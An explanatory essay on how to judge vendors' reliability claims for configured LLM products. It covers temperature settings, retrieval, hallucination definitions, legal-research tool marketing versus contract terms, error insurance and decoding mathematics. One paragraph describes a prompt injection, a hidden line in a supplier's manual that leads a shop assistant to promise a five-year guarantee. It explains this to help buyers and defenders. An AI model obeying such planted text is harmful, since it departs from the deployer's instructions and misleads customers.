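# What vendor reliability claims about configured LLM products actually warrant

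## Configured products and the errors they make

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Companies usually sell an LLM as part of a configured product, such as a customer service assistant or a legal research tool, which combines the model with chosen settings, standing instructions, a collection of documents and some filters. The vendor sells the product, the deployer puts it in front of users, and the buyer pays for it; deployer and buyer are often the same firm. The model usually comes from a model maker such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which rents out its models through an interface for programmers (an API). Many vendors build on a model they did not train and cannot inspect.

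Vendors of configured products may claim that the assistant "runs at low temperature", "sticks to the facts", or makes fewer than a stated number of errors per thousand answers. To judge such claims, a buyer needs to know roughly what happens between a customer's question and the reply, because different companies control different steps and errors can occur at any of them.

### One question and its route through the product

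Suppose a kitchen equipment shop runs an assistant on its website, and a customer types, "I bought a coffee machine three weeks ago and opened it. Can I still return it?" The shop takes back unopened goods for thirty days but opened goods for only fourteen, so the right answer is no.

Before the model receives the question, the product puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the deployer or the vendor writes. Anthropic's API reference describes it as a way to give the model context and instructions, such as a goal or a role. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to answer only from the shop's documents and to pass legal disputes to a member of staff. The deployer can change any of it, but the model maker decides how much weight it has. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls OpenAI's scheme for this the chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*,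 a commentary, gives the order as the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and then default guidelines, and adds that the model by default ignores instructions in untrusted data. Under the Model Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. "Answer only from the shop's documents" therefore ranks high, but the model still has to interpret and follow it, and models sometimes fail at either.

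The product then searches the shop's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The deployer usually supplies the documents and the vendor the search software. Either can cause a wrong answer before the model starts writing. The shop may have left last year's policy in the collection, or the search may find the paragraph on unopened goods and miss the one on opened goods. The model would then accurately report the passage it received and wrongly tell the customer yes. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) observe in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for testing models, that retrieval can improve factual accuracy but that the results may still need checking by hand.

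To generate a reply, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. According to Anthropic's reference, results will not be fully deterministic even at zero. A token's probability also doesn't measure whether the resulting sentence is true.

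Deployers could set the temperature for years, but on many of the newest models they no longer can. According to Anthropic's *Class* page, a reference for its Ruby software library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject every value except 1.0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is possible on some of the smaller GPT-6 models but not on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Google later withdrew the control, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* instructs developers to delete the setting and offers them a thinking level instead. Thinking level has a different function, which Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*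 (2026) explains as controlling how long the model may work on a hidden draft before it answers.

When a model maker withdraws the temperature control, the way it does so affects whether vendors describe the setting correctly. A request to a recent Claude model at temperature 0.2 fails with an error message, so the deployer finds out at once. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, released in July 2026, accepts the same request but ignores the number. The shop's configuration file would contain a temperature of 0.2 while the model ran at its default of 1.0, and a vendor who relied on the file would in good faith wrongly tell buyers that the assistant ran at low temperature.

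The output filter comes last and checks the reply before the customer sees it. It may be a list of forbidden words or another call to a language model, which can make mistakes just as the first model can. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building such checks, asks a model to review inputs and outputs. In *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*, the developer Pouyanpi (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning models rejected the temperature of 0.001 that the toolkit requested for these reviews, and proposed a fix.

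The deployer or vendor chooses these filters, but the model maker adds its own. Claude Opus 5.5 ships with safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject and can decline them on that basis. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists biology and cybersecurity among the subjects. These classifiers would not stop a wrong answer about a coffee machine. A deployer can also opt in to having a substitute model answer when the first declines for policy reasons, according to a later Anthropic API reference. The customer then gets an answer from a model that the vendor may never have tested in that product.

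The part of the product that the model maker supplies also changes with each new version. If a deployer has never set an effort level, moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowers it from high to medium, because the default is different. The newer model also tends to think more per turn at any given level. Anthropic advises developers to compare effort levels again after the switch. A buyer with last year's test results needs to know which version produced them.

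### Four kinds of error

The most obvious kind of error is a false statement about the world. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. If a user asks it, after the 2024 Paris Games, when the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo, 2021.

A reply can also contain a statement that the supplied document does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the agency rejected it. That summary is both unsupported and false, but an unsupported statement can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model writes 1998, the correct year. This is still an error if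 the model's task was to report the document's contents. The kitchen shop runs the same risk whenever its policy differs from the usual one in the trade, since the model may give the customer the usual one.

Models also invent answers about things that do not exist. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and describes its unique collections of novels. Any supplied documents would neither confirm nor contradict the description, and the model should have said it knew of no such place. *HalluLens* includes a set of questions about nonexistent things. A model's fabrication rate is the share of such questions to which it gives a specific answer. Any question or record that contains an invented detail is a false-premise input, whether someone planted the detail or misremembered it.

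Finally, somebody may induce an error on purpose. A supplier could hide a line in a product manual instructing any assistant that processes it to promise a five-year guarantee. The shop uploads the manual, the search retrieves the page, and the assistant makes the promise. The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text that a third party plants in a model's input to make the model depart from the deployer's instructions. OpenAI's ranking is meant to deal with this by putting untrusted data at the bottom. But OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files, and strongly recommends that developers audit the files their model can reach. Ordinary customers' questions contain few such attacks, if any, so a buyer can learn very little from a test built from those questions about how the product handles them.

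People often use "hallucination" for several of these errors, but researchers disagree about which ones it covers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which depart from known facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which drift from the input or violate the user's instructions. Bang and colleagues exclude factuality from the definition. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the supplied input, so the answer about Tokyo does not count, because it matches what the model learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar division. The argument for separating the two is that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, whereas a tester can judge hallucination against the evidence the model was supposed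 to use.

That division makes sense for people who build models, because the remedies differ, but it suits buyers badly. A product that consistently gave out-of-date answers could get a perfect score on a hallucination test of this design. The broader sense of hallucination is more useful to a buyer because it covers any output stated as fact that is false or that the given sources do not support. "Sticks to the facts" has the same ambiguity, since the facts might be those of the world or those in the shop's documents. The Google example shows that a product cannot always stick to both.

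### Averages, rates and bounds

Suppose the vendor tests two system prompts on the same 500 questions, and the assistant makes 40 errors with the first and 20 with the second. The vendor can fairly say that the second prompt lowered the average error rate on those questions. But the average doesn't show whether the second prompt also introduced new errors. It could have removed 30 wrong answers about delivery times and added 10 about refunds.

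The same test yields a measured error rate of 4 per cent, or 20 errors in 500 answers. That rate applies only to those questions, that version of the product and the graders' definition of an error. It also depends on how the graders treated refusals. If refusals don't count as errors, an assistant that referred every question to a member of staff would have an error rate of zero. Bang and colleagues point out that a model that abstains when it is uncertain produces less hallucinated content without gaining any knowledge.

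A bound is a limit that the error rate will not exceed under stated conditions. A good test result is not enough to establish one. If a product has a 1 per cent chance of error on each question, independently of the others, it will answer 100 questions without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), so a clean run of 100 questions cannot rule out a 1 per cent error rate. Testing can support a bound, at a stated level of confidence, if the tester draws enough questions at random from those the product will face and nobody changes the product afterwards.

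Sometimes a bound on a product's errors follows from its design, without any sampling. Anthropic's API can attach citations to an answer. According to the API reference, the cited text for search results always equals the contents of the cited passage. If the software works as documented, the customer will never see a misquotation in that field. The specification does not limit how often the cited passage fails to support the sentence beside it.

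### Two senses of "warrant"

The word "warrant" has two senses that both apply to reliability claims and are easy to confuse. Evidence warrants a belief when it justifies that belief, and a seller warrants a product by promising that it will be as described.

American sales law defines the seller's sense of "warrant." Under Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-313*, the state's enactment of a Uniform Commercial Code provision, a seller's promise or statement of fact about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A description or sample can do the same. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but mere opinion or commendation does not create one. "Runs at a temperature of 0.2" looks like a statement of fact, and "the smartest assistant in retail" looks like commendation. A lawyer could argue "sticks to the facts"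 either way. The section covers goods, and an assistant that customers reach over the internet may count as a service, so the rule may not apply.

A vendor can give a warranty without having evidence that its product is reliable. It might promise to refund a month's fee for every wrong answer without knowing how many there will be. The buyer could enforce that promise but would have learned little about the error rate. A buyer can also have good reason to trust a product that has no warranty, for example if an independent laboratory has tested it thoroughly and found few errors. The vendor would still owe nothing if the next version did worse.

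### What a setting can settle

A configuration claim, such as "runs at low temperature", describes how the product is set up. Someone with access to the product's requests can check it, provided they also find out whether the model maker honours the setting. An outcome claim, such as "sticks to the facts", describes what the product does. Its truth depends on the documents, the search, the model, the filters and the customers' questions, so it can't be confirmed by reading a configuration file. A rate claim is an outcome claim with a number attached. A guarantee is either a claim that an error cannot happen or a contractual promise to pay if it does.

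When a vendor offers a configuration claim as a reason to believe an outcome claim, the inference may or may not be sound. Greedy decoding, for example, would make the shop's assistant give much the same answer to the same question each time. But if the search had fetched the wrong paragraph, the customer with the opened coffee machine would get the wrong answer each time. For each assurance a vendor gives, the question is whether it follows from a setting or can only be checked by testing the finished product.

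## What vendors say in advertising, documentation and contracts

Vendors rarely distinguish between configuration claims, outcome claims, rate claims and guarantees. An advertisement may describe a setting and then promise that the product cannot err, while the contract for the same product may disclaim that promise. Legal research tools are the best-documented case, because their vendors published a great deal and because lawyers who cited invented cases in their filings had to explain themselves to judges. A vendor's page shows what the vendor claims but is weak evidence that the claim is true.

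### Sorting real claims

Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, sold lawyers an assistant called CoCounsel, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Casetext's *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys*, its engineers had instructed the platform to answer from passages in the company's legal databases or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The statement about the instruction is a configuration claim. It is true if every request to the model includes the instruction, which anyone who can see the requests can check. "No opportunity" is a guarantee, and a single hallucinated answer would refute it. The instruction can't guarantee this, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions and searches sometimes return the wrong passage. Casetext also described screening answers for potential inaccuracies before users saw them, which suggests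 that its engineers expected some.

Configuration claims of this sort are still common. Thomson Reuters writes that professional systems use retrieval "to ensure that answers are only coming from validated materials". A buyer can check which collection a product searches, but that doesn't show that answers come only from that collection, because the model may instead write what it learned in training, as in the example of Google's founding date.

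Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, which presents a tool in the company's Westlaw research service, makes an outcome claim. Erik Lindberg, a senior director at the company, describes the hallucinations of ChatGPT and similar tools and then says, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Testing this claim requires deciding what "avoid" means. A single hallucination would disprove it if "avoid" means that the tool never hallucinates, but if it means that the tool hallucinates less than ChatGPT, someone has to put the same questions to both.

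Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, later said the tool was about 90 per cent accurate in internal tests. The company had put hundreds of real research questions to it. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. That is a respectable method, and few vendors describe theirs at all. But the figure holds only for questions like those in the test, and a Stanford University team that chose different questions measured a much lower accuracy. Dahn said this was because the team had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Both figures could therefore be right. When Artificial Lawyer asked Thomson Reuters whether it would publish its tests, the company replied that it was exploring a consortium to develop shared benchmarks (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024).

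Some rate claims are much bolder. Pieces Technologies, which supplies AI software to hospitals, claimed fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. Other claims give no number. The Stanford paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". A buyer could hardly prove that wrong, since nobody has specified what rate counts as "nearly zero".

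### "Hallucination-free" and the word "linked"

The Stanford team collected strong claims from the legal market. Casetext claimed to be "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. None of the three had published evidence for its claim, and their marketing often did not define "hallucination".

LexisNexis worded the October 2023 press release for its assistant, Lexis+ AI, with some care. The company advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" but said of the product's answers only that it "minimizes the risk of invented content". Readers did not always notice the difference. LawNext (2023), a legal technology news site, quoted the phrase about citations correctly but used "hallucination-free answers to legal questions" in its headline.

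After the Stanford study appeared, Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at LexisNexis, replied in Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study had found. He also explained that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. A citation without a link is one that LexisNexis could not validate against its own collection, and the product tells the user so.

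On this explanation, LexisNexis promises only that a real document lies behind each linked citation. The promise would still be kept if an answer misstated the law or included an invented case without a link.

A vendor can keep a promise this narrow through software design. If the product adds a link only after finding the cited document in the database, no link will lead to an invented case, however badly the model performs. This limit on errors comes from the design, like the one on Anthropic's citations, and it has some value to a lawyer who fears citing a nonexistent case.

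The promise of linked citations offers no protection against a false account of a real case. The Stanford team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The assistant offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by a different judge. If the citation had a link, the promise was kept, even though a lawyer who trusted the answer would have been wrong about nearly everything in it. The law firm Steptoe notes that a link shows that a source exists, but not "that the source supports the sentence".

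Thomson Reuters had its own narrow definition of "hallucinations". It told Artificial Lawyer that it had traditionally used the word to mean fabrications by the system, and that it rarely saw these in its Westlaw tool, although the underlying models "all hallucinate", even with retrieval. Under that definition, a false statement about a real case is an inaccuracy, not a hallucination. This helps explain Dahn's remark, which Legal Current's *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision* reprints from the news site Above the Law, that solving hallucinations is a low bar for people who know what they are doing. The Stanford team counted any answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported it, so the same answer could be a hallucination in the study but not in the company's records.

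LexisNexis has since changed its wording. Damien Charlotin compared archived and current versions of vendors' pages in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026). In a 2024 article, Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis vice-president, had written that "our promise is not perfection" but that all linked citations were hallucination-free. LexisNexis later replaced "Hallucination-Free" in the article's title with "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph, though the original survived on its Australian site. In the British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen promises only that all results have linked citations, and a few lines later she advises readers on what to do when a citation has no link.

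A vendor can soften its wording without narrowing its claim. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was advertising ways in which Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination, which sounds more modest than "hallucination-free". One was that legal citations are "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources". Read literally, this covers every citation and says that each has a link, whereas the 2023 promise covered only citations that had links.

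Charlotin found a more mixed record than expected, having anticipated that vendors generally promised perfection and then retreated. Harvey, a legal AI company, published its own hallucination rate and seems never to have promised hallucination-free output. UnlikelyAI led its marketing with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025 and later dropped the phrase. CourtAid, a smaller vendor, still had a 2023 post online about "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination". Charlotin looked only at written marketing, and salespeople may have gone further in person.

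At least one litigant read LexisNexis's promise too broadly. Defending a faulty filing in an American court, the litigant quoted Wellen's paragraph and said they had relied on the platform's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the attorney $3,500. The case shows that a lawyer, though trained to read qualifications, could take the promise as a reason not to check. It doesn't show that LexisNexis broke the promise, because Charlotin does not establish whether the bad citations had links.

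### Temperature as a selling point

Vendors of customer service assistants instead infer that a low temperature produces true answers. In *AI Temperature Setting*, SiteSpeak, which sells website chatbots, recommends a temperature of 0.1 to 0.3 for customer support "for consistent, factual responses" and says that higher temperatures make hallucinations more likely. Temperature does roughly control consistency, but "factual" is a claim about outcomes, and SiteSpeak offers no test results for it. Customers also could not follow the advice on the newest models that reject or ignore the setting.

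CustomGPT.ai, a competitor, tells customers nearly the opposite in *How Can I Control the "Temperature" or Creativity of My Business AI*: "Temperature controls variability, not truth." It adds that at a low temperature, a model without the right information can give the same wrong answer more consistently. The company ranks low temperature below both grounding answers in sources and instructing the model to admit when the sources contain no answer. It attributes part of this ranking to "enterprise benchmarks" but names none.

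CustomGPT.ai bases its guarantee on retrieval rather than temperature. It says that its combination of restricted sources, citations and checks means the AI "cannot invent information". Yet the company also lists wrong retrieval among the usual causes of hallucination and sells a verification step to flag unsupported claims. A buyer who has learned to distrust "low temperature" could easily accept "cannot invent" from the same vendor, although it is a much stronger claim.

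Salesforce, a large supplier of business software, is more cautious, writing in *Is Your Generative AI Making Things Up?* that hallucinations "are not likely to go away completely". It advises customers to tell the model to say when it does not know. Customers can confirm that they have given this instruction, but they can find out how often the model follows it only by testing.

### What the contract promises

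In its *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 5 June, LexisNexis warrants that it has the right to provide its service and that it will not train language models on customers' inputs, but it does not warrant accuracy. It provides the service "as is", states that AI systems "may not be accurate or error-free", and requires users to verify what they get. Although Wellen had advertised answers grounded in sources "that can be relied upon with confidence", customers who sign these terms "assume all risks and liabilities in relying on the Online Services".

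LexisNexis also caps its liability on any claim at the customer's direct damages or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is less. If a law firm that pays $20,000 a year files a brief containing an invented case and loses a client worth $200,000, it could recover at most $20,000. It would probably recover nothing, because LexisNexis excludes liability for errors in the service and for consequential losses.

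Thomson Reuters offered buyers slightly more. The American version of its *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) warranted that its services would materially conform to the accompanying documentation, which it defined to include guides and other materials about what the services can do. An accuracy claim in a user guide might therefore have bound the company where the same claim in an advertisement would not. But the only remedy was repair or replacement, and customers accepted sole responsibility for the accuracy of any output. The newer text is the one to read before signing today, since Thomson Reuters' *Customer Contracting Hub* dates the latest American update 1 September 2026.

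Warnings inside the product weaken a warranty of this kind further. Since its launch, the Westlaw tool has carried a notice on its home page that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies", so a tool that makes mistakes still matches its description. By Dahn's figure of 90 per cent, "occasionally" meant about one answer in ten, more often than many readers would guess.

Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) has since barred customers from using output to help them give legal advice unless a qualified professional reviews it first. A lawyer who passes on an unchecked answer therefore breaches the contract, whatever the advertising led the lawyer to expect. The policy takes precedence over every other document in the agreement. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) cover data and the ownership of output and contain no promise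 of accuracy.

Both companies' contracts contain clauses meant to stop their advertising from becoming an express warranty. Under the LexisNexis terms, the agreement replaces all earlier representations on its subject. In the 2023 Thomson Reuters terms, each side declares that it has not relied on any statement outside the contract. If a court enforces these clauses, a buyer who read "100% hallucination-free" and then signed has no express warranty based on that claim, only access to a service that may give wrong answers.

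A court might not enforce these limits on liability in full. Both companies disclaim liability only as far as the law allows, and the Thomson Reuters cap does not apply to fraud. A regulator who objects to an advertisement is not a party to the contract. Still, a buyer who wants the advertised accuracy would do better to write it into the order form, along with the test for a breach. The Thomson Reuters order form prevails over the general terms, but not over the usage policy.

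It is easy to compare an advertisement with the wrong contract. In April 2026 Android Authority contrasted Microsoft's business advertising for its Copilot assistant with terms of use that describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". Office Watch pointed out that this clause applies to individuals and that business customers have different terms. ITPro reports that Microsoft has confirmed the wording needs an update.

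### Insurance against errors

A vendor or deployer can also buy insurance against some of the risk. Armilla, a start-up, sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover damages and legal fees if someone sues over an AI tool's performance. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint from the Financial Times, explains that the policies pay only if the tool performed below initial expectations, so a mistake alone is not enough. Armilla's example is a chatbot that used to give correct information 95 per cent of the time and now does so 85 per cent.

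Armilla's policy therefore insures against a decline in performance. The solicitor Joanna Wallens calls it cover for "model drift" in *AI hallucinations cover launched in first wave of new insurance products* (2025). If a chatbot was right 85 per cent of the time at the start and remained so, it would answer roughly one question in seven wrongly without triggering the policy. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented, and Armilla said its policy would have covered that loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

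General technology policies may pay for AI errors too, but often not much. A broker at Lockton gave the example of a policy that covers up to $5 million in losses but only $25,000 for AI. Insurance can still be some evidence of reliability, because Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and an underwriter at Chaucer said his firm would not insure systems that break down too often. A buyer whose vendor advertises such cover should ask for the starting accuracy the insurer accepted and the questions used to measure it.

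### The vendors' case

The vendors can fairly reply that they hid none of this. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters publish their terms, and the Westlaw notice has been on the tool's home page since launch. Steve Assie (2025), a general manager at Thomson Reuters, says the company tells customers in every product to have a person verify AI results. Thomson Reuters (2024) adds that most of the attorneys who saw the tool before its release wanted it immediately. It says they thought the benefits outweighed an occasional error because they would find the error when they read the cases.

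This is a good argument for lawyers, who have a professional duty to read what they cite and access to a library. It is much weaker for the kitchen shop's customer, who asks the assistant about a refund because she doesn't want to read the policy. Even for lawyers, time spent checking reduces the time the tool saves. A warning that AI may be wrong also gives no indication of how often it is wrong.

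Vendors can also point out that many of their claims are comparative. Lindberg was contrasting Westlaw with ChatGPT, and the Stanford team did find that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Such comparisons don't stay accurate for long. Charlotin regards the study's headline figures as outdated because both legal tools and general models have improved so much, and Steptoe now considers general models capable of legal research on their own. Some claims are worded as comparisons but also promise an absolute result. LexisNexis wrote that "unlike other vendors" it delivered citations that were "100% hallucination-free", which is a guarantee regardless of how other vendors perform.

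The table gives each claim's literal meaning and the meaning a buyer would probably take from it. LawNext's headline supports the likely reading of the LexisNexis citation claim. The other likely readings are inferences from ordinary usage.

| Claim | Literal meaning | Likely reading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiteSpeak: low temperature for "consistent, factual responses" | At this setting, answers vary less and are factual | The assistant will be right | Proof that the model honours the setting; error rates for the same product at several temperatures |
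| Casetext: the platform must answer from its databases or not at all | The instruction exists | Every answer comes from the databases | The requests sent to the model; a test with questions that the databases cannot answer |
| LexisNexis: "hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Every linked citation leads to a real document | The answers contain nothing invented | For the links, an inspection of how the software adds them; for the answers, grading by lawyers |
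| Thomson Reuters: "We avoid that" | Hallucinations are absent, or rarer than in ChatGPT | The tool does not hallucinate | A definition of hallucination; the same questions put to both tools |
| Thomson Reuters: approximately 90 per cent accuracy | About nine in ten answers passed the company's own test | Nine in ten answers to my questions will be right | The test questions, grading rules and product version; a sample of the buyer's own questions |
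| LexisNexis: "reduces" hallucination risk | Hallucinations are rarer than with some unnamed alternative | Hallucinations are rare | The name of the alternative and the error rate of each |
| CustomGPT.ai: the AI "cannot invent information" | Invention is impossible | The same | A design that blocks every unsupported statement; a clean test run would not be enough |
| Armilla: cover for losses from chatbot errors | The insurer pays if performance falls below the expected level | The insurer pays when the chatbot is wrong | The policy wording; the starting accuracy and how the insurer measured it |

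## What temperature does to a model's answers

SiteSpeak recommends that its customers use a low temperature to get consistent, factual answers. The formula behind the setting shows that a low temperature makes answers more consistent, but it makes them more factual only if the model's most probable answer is usually correct.

Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which engineers call a logit. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

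p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate token i, p_i is the probability of picking it, and T is the temperature. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every candidate j, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing by T widens the gaps between the scores when T is small and narrows them when T is large. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is greedy decoding.

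### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks in what year something happened. The candidates are Years A, B and C, each a single token, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so Year A has a probability of 7.39/13.52, or 55 per cent. A temperature of 0.2 divides the scores by 0.2, giving 10, 7.5 and 2.5, and raises Year A from 1.6 times as likely as Year B to 12 times as likely.

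| Temperature | Year A (score 2.0) | Year B (score 1.5) | Year C (score 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its leading answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. If Year A is correct, the model is right 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 92 per cent at 0.2, and always under greedy decoding. If Year B is correct, it is right a third of the time at 1, about 8 per cent at 0.2, and never under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature does not fix a wrong leading answer, since with these scores the model gives Year B at most 35 per cent of the time at any temperature.

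A vendor may still have a good reason to turn the temperature down. If Year A were right for 80 of 100 questions with these same scores, and Year B for the other 20, the model would get about 50 right at a temperature of 1 and 80 under greedy decoding. But if Year A were right for only 30 and Year B for 70, greedy decoding would reduce the number of right answers from about 40 to 30. Only experiments can show which case a real product resembles.

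Low temperature also makes repeated answers agree more often, which hides a useful warning sign. With the scores above, a customer who asked three times would have a 20 per cent chance of getting the same year each time at a temperature of 1, and a 79 per cent chance at 0.2. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would have reason to distrust the model on that question. At a low temperature, it would have been more likely to repeat one wrong date three times, which is much easier to mistake for knowledge.

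A setting called top-p also controls randomness. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains that the model goes through the candidates from the most probable down, keeps them until their probabilities add up to the top-p value, and drops the rest. In the example, a top-p of 0.5 would leave only Year A, which has 55 per cent by itself. The product would then give the greedy answer every time, even though its vendor could truthfully say that it ran at a temperature of 1.

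### One token at a time

Most answers are longer than one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without comparing whole answers, so it can miss the answer to which the model assigns the highest overall probability.

In the birthday question, suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10 per cent and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over the 365 possible dates. Each date gets about a quarter of one per cent, so "I don't know" is by far the most probable answer. But if the model writes dates with the day first, one digit at a time, the 120 dates from the 10th to the 19th of each month all start with a 1. The digit 1 then has a probability of about 30 per cent as the first token, three times that of the "I" in "I don't know". Greedy decoding picks the 1, and the model goes on to make up a date.

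A different way of splitting dates into tokens could reverse this outcome. If the model wrote the whole day as one token, each day would have a probability of about 3 per cent or less, and "I don't know" would be the most probable option. A vendor who sets the temperature to zero to make an assistant cautious is therefore relying on details unrelated to caution. Software can instead search for the most probable whole answer, which takes more computation, but that answer may still be false.

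### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding often produces different outputs for the same input, although in theory it involves no chance. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines.

A model's scores are sums of many numbers. Computers round the intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

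The variation comes from other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. The effect on the scores is tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may then change too. Engineers often attribute the variation to the processor's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time.

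The laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this difference made the answers less consistent but no less accurate.

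Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. Only the company that runs the servers can make this change, so a vendor who rents a model through an API can't promise that the same question will always get the same answer unless that company promises it too.

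### Errors that no temperature can remove

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so nobody could work them out from other knowledge. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, use such facts to argue that models will make some errors even if their training data contain none.

Their argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that makes them useful as assistants. The first step connects writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random errors and asks the model to sort them. Any language model can do this, after a fashion, if the tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. In the simplest case, without a user's question, the paper proves that

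err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. Their ratio is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own output exceeds the probability threshold and how often the training text does. The paper shows that ordinary base training tends to make δ small, so a base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

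The paper then estimates a base model's error rate. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independent of every other question's answer. It also assumes that the training data contain either that answer or "I don't know". Under these assumptions, the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong.

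Facts that appear only once indicate how many facts are missing altogether. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples, the 20 per cent would become about 18 per cent.

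Greedy decoding can make a model's output badly miscalibrated, since it turns a 55 per cent preference into a certainty. δ may then be so large that the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. But a simpler conclusion from the same assumptions holds for any decoding rule. If a person's birthday was missing from the training data, nothing the model learned depends on the right date. Temperature affects which date the user is likely to see, but any date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether the software samples it or takes the top score.

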